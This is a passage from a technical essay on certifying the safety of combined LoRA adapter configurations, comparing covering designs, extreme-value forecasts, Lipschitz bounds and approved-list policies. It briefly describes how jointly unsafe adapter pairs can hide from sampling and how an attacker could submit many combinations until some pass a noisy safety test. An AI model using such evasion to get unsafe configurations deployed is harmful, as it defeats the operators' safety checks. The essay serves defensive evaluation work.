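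Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a tester can run many copies at once and so send requests much faster than users do. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that this helps, and in their example the test time falls to 16 days if the system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. Three million clean responses would put one configuration's harmful-compliance rate below one in a million, which is expensive but possible. Doing the same for all 18,473 configurations would take 55 billion responses.

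### An argument with four premises

A limited set of tests can bound every configuration if the tester also makes assumptions about how failures arise. The argument needs four:

1. Every failing configuration contains a set of at most t components that fails on its own.
2. Other active components never mask a failure.
3. A test always reveals a failure that is present.
4. The pool, the weights and the settings stay as they were during the tests.

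Suppose the tests achieve t-way coverage and all pass. If an untested configuration failed, it would contain a failing set of at most t components. At least one test would include that set, and nothing in the test would mask the failure, so that test would fail. Since every test passed, no untested configuration fails. With t = 2, the 384 tests of the covering design would bound all 18,473 configurations.

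The reasoning is valid, so the bound holds if its premises are true. The limit on t is the hardest premise to justify, because nobody has measured how many adapters a failure usually needs, and an attacker can choose the number. If some failures need three adapters, the 384 tests leave most triples unchecked. Setting t = 3 makes the premise true, since the system never loads more than three adapters. But the tester then has to run all 17,296 triples, only 6 per cent fewer tests than running every combination.

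If masking is possible, a passing test clears only the configuration it ran. Testing the base model, every adapter and every pair separately takes 1,177 tests and removes the need to assume that masking doesn't occur. If no failure needs more than two adapters, these tests also bound the triples, because a triple can fail only if it contains a failing adapter or pair.

The bound becomes looser and less certain when tests can miss failures. With 200 prompts and a limit of 5 per cent, a configuration with a true rate of 10 per cent passes about 0.8 per cent of the time. If all 384 tests pass, the tester can therefore be 99 per cent confident that none of the tested configurations has a rate of 10 per cent or more. But about 15 harmless configurations would fail by chance and need another test. Allowing one retest for each failure lowers the confidence to about 98 per cent.

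This calculation ignores errors in judging the answers and differences between runs, which can be large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reasoning model and three retrained versions of it twice on 200 harmful requests. The models always chose the most likely next token, which should produce the same text each time. One retrained version gave 20 unsafe responses in the first run and 11 in the second, so it looked worse than the original model in one run and better in the other. Tiny rounding differences had probably changed the text partway through. When eight responses were sampled per request instead, this version and the original had almost identical rates of unsafe responses, at 15.3 and 15.4 per cent. Those rates were well above the ones in both earlier runs, so always choosing the most likely token had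 made both models look safer.

The three AI judges used by Latif and colleagues also disagreed, marking about 23, 16 and 11 per cent of the same responses as unsafe. With a fixed limit on unsafe responses, the choice of judge could decide whether a configuration passes. However, the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so comparisons between configurations are more reliable than any single pass or failure.

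If the pool or the weights change, the old results still apply to unchanged configurations, although a router can alter more configurations than the operator expects. Changing a setting can also affect safety. When Latif and colleagues switched on visible reasoning in four sizes of Qwen3 without changing the weights, the share of unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

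Another approach is to measure a sample and use its highest results to forecast the worst result in a larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt, they measured p, the probability that the model shows an unwanted behaviour, and converted it to the score −ln(−ln p). They then plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. They extended the line to forecast the scores of rarer prompts.

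In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose a tester applies this to configurations and finds that one in 100 has a harmful-compliance rate of at least 2 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 4 per cent. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 3.91 to 3.22, a factor of 0.82. The forecast for one in 10,000 is 2.65, a rate of about 7 per cent. For the worst of 18,473 configurations, the forecast rate is about 8 per cent, so the tester should expect a failure even though nothing in the sample exceeded the limit.

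Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. They found that 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value and 34 per cent were too low. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but they cannot serve as worst-case bounds, which should never be too low.

Jones and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the problem of configurations. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to assign the model different fields of work and personalities. They then forecast the highest probability, under any system prompt, that the model would choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points when no sampled system prompt had made the harmful option the likelier choice, which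 is when a developer most needs a forecast.

Configurations, like system prompts, can be sampled at random, and going from 1,000 to 18,473 is a shorter extrapolation than many in the study. But configurations differ from prompts in ways that make the forecasts less reliable.

Measurement noise is one problem. Jones and colleagues could usually read p from the model's output probabilities, but a harmful-compliance rate from 200 prompts is only an estimate. If 1,000 configurations all had a true rate of 3 per cent, the highest measured rate would be about 7.5 per cent, and the line would be fitted to sampling noise. Measuring refusal probabilities instead would reduce the noise.

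Configurations also share adapters. Each of the 48 adapters occurs in 1,129 of the 18,473 configurations, so one bad adapter could account for all ten highest scores. The forecast would then describe that adapter and miss problems elsewhere.

The most serious problem is an isolated failure, which does not show up in the scores of other configurations. When Ding paired each of two jointly unsafe adapters with an unrelated one, the dangerous behaviour largely disappeared. A sample that misses the dangerous pair could therefore look entirely normal and make the forecast look normal too.

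### Limits based on the size of weight changes

A proof that small weight changes have small effects would make sampling unnecessary. Suppose a base model's harmful-compliance rate is m below the limit, and changing the weights by a distance d can raise the rate by at most L × d, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Then every model within a distance m/L of the base model passes.

This would suit adapters well, because when a server adds three adapters at full strength, the combined weight change can't be larger than the sum of their sizes. An operator who accepts only adapters no larger than a third of m/L could therefore bound all 18,473 configurations, regardless of interaction strength or masking, by measuring the size of 48 adapters.

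The difficulty is finding a value of L small enough to be useful. For one layer, *FragileFlow* (2026) gives the inequality

‖(W + ΔW)h − Wh‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖h‖

Here h is the layer's input, ‖h‖ is its length and ‖ΔW‖ is the most the weight change can stretch any vector. Later layers can amplify the difference, and a proven bound has to cover the case where each one does so as much as possible. If the difference after one layer is 0.1, and each of 31 later layers could double it, the limit on the final difference is about 215 million, though the real difference might be less than 1. *FragileFlow* calls this kind of bound "explicit but conservative".

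*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) shows how loose such limits are even when researchers design a model around them. The team trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, with 145 million parameters while limiting how much a change in the input could change the output. With a limit of 10, accuracy on internet text was 21 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unrestricted model. A model that matched the unrestricted one's accuracy had a limit of 10²⁶⁴. Its largest internal value was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so its actual behaviour was far from the worst case. Limits on weight changes have the same problem, because the effect of changing an early layer depends on how sensitive later layers are to their inputs.

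*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) gives an upper limit on how far merging adapters can shift the base model's margin, which is the lead of the correct answer over its rivals. The limit is proportional to the sum of the adapters' coefficients. Adding three adapters at full strength makes the limit three times as large as for one, while averaging adapters keeps it the same however many are merged. The formula contains a constant with no stated value, so it can't be used to certify any particular merge.

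*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) used an estimate of L instead of a proven value. The experiment changed the weights of a rank-4 adapter for GPT-2, a small, old language model. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, less than doubled. Scrivens estimated L by probing 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a precaution. The resulting value, 0.168, would allow a distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped the distance at 2.53, half the size of the adapter's own weights. All 50 random changes tested within that distance were safe.

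By the rule of three, 50 clean tests still allow up to about 6 per cent of the changes in that region to be unsafe. Random directions are also a poor way to look for the worst case. The adapter has 147,456 weights, and in that many dimensions the typical cosine between a random direction and any particular harmful one is about 1/384. A random step of 2.53 therefore typically moves the adapter less than 0.01 in the harmful direction, whereas training could move it entirely in that direction. Scrivens acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the estimate of L. The fully proved version covers at most 17,408 weights, about a third of what a rank-6 adapter uses for one attention matrix in Llama 2 7B, and neither version covers refusals.

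In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give each weight its own permitted range instead of using a single constant. They calculate the worst accuracy that any weights within those ranges could produce, then widen the ranges as far as possible while keeping that accuracy at or above a chosen minimum. If each of three adapters changed every weight by no more than a third of the permitted amount, the sum of their changes would stay within the ranges.

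The method gave useful guarantees for tasks such as detecting hate speech, but the researchers applied it only to a single layer trained on the output of a frozen language model. The calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as networks get deeper, and the early layers may have almost no room to change. This is a severe restriction for LoRA adapters, which usually change layers throughout a model. The guarantee must also allow for the limited number of test prompts. With a formula that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, certifying a limit of 5 per cent for a model with a measured rate of 3 per cent takes about 3,750 prompts.

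Measuring outputs avoids the problem of amplification through the layers. Latif and colleagues give a limit based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one model's distribution of responses differs from another's. If the average divergence is κ, the share of unsafe responses can't differ by more than √(κ/2). A divergence of 0.0008 would limit the change to 2 percentage points. However, the tester has to measure κ for each configuration, on the kind of prompt that users send. Latif and colleagues measured small divergences with a safety instruction in the prompt, and note that these don't limit the change when the instruction is absent.

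### Allowing only what can be tested

The most dependable way to bound the worst configuration is to let users load so few configurations that a tester can run them all. Each one then has its own test result, so the bound needs no assumption about masking or interaction strength.

Suppose users of a service load 200 different combinations. Testing each with 200 prompts takes 40,000 responses, while using Latif and colleagues' full set of 1,636 prompts would take 327,200. The larger set makes the results much more reliable. A configuration with a true rate of 6 per cent would pass about 4 per cent of the time instead of a third, and one with a true rate of 3 per cent would almost never fail. Testing the whole free-choice system would take far more responses than either test, even at 200 prompts per configuration.

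| What the server allows | Configurations | Responses at 200 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| At most one adapter | 49 | 9,800 |
| An approved list of 200 combinations | 200 | 40,000 |
| At most two adapters | 1,177 | 235,400 |
| At most three adapters | 18,473 | 3,694,600 |

With an approved list, the server refuses every combination that hasn't passed. Users lose access to the other 18,273 configurations, though most users may never have wanted one. If the listed combinations account for 98 per cent of combined requests, a service with 16,000 such requests a day will refuse 320 of them, mostly from people with unusual needs.

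The list also has to fix the adapters' coefficients. If all 200 combinations have three adapters, and users can choose from four coefficients for each adapter, the list contains 12,800 configurations and takes 2.56 million responses to test. It should also identify adapters by their weights instead of their names.

A cap on the number of active adapters is simpler and lets users choose any adapters within the limit. A cap of one rules out combinations of adapters, which would have affected 1.6 per cent of requests in the image-generation service described earlier. A cap of two allows every pair but no triples, so a user who needs adapters for a language, a subject and a format has to give one up. The server also has to block pre-merged files.

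Capping the number of adapters in a configuration suits small pools. With 958 adapters and a cap of two, there are 459,362 configurations, which would take about 92 million responses to test. Testing an approved list of 200 configurations takes the same number of responses however large the pool is.

Testing on first request gives users more choice. When someone asks for a new combination, the server tests it before loading it and stores the result for later users. The operator tests only the combinations that people request, but the first user to request each one has to wait. If the answers average 750 tokens and the server produces 2,000 tokens a second, 200 prompts take 75 seconds and 1,636 take about ten minutes. In the meantime, the server could offer the base model or a combination that has already passed.

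Every new request gives a bad combination another chance to pass. Someone who submits 1,000 combinations with true rates of 10 per cent can expect about eight to pass a 200-prompt test. Scrivens shows that making an inaccurate test strict enough to prevent this also rejects many good combinations. Suppose the scores of good and bad combinations differ by one standard deviation. A test that passed only one in a million bad combinations would pass only about 87 in a million good ones. If more prompts widened the gap to four standard deviations, the same formula would give about 226,000 in a million. The operator can also limit how many new combinations each user may request and retest the ones that pass.

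These restrictions also work with a router that chooses adapters once per prompt. The operator can make it choose the best match from the approved list, or have the server test each new set with fixed weights before using it. Some prompts will then get a less suitable set of adapters. A router that chooses again for every token has far too many possible paths to list, so users would have to give up token-level routing to get the same bound.
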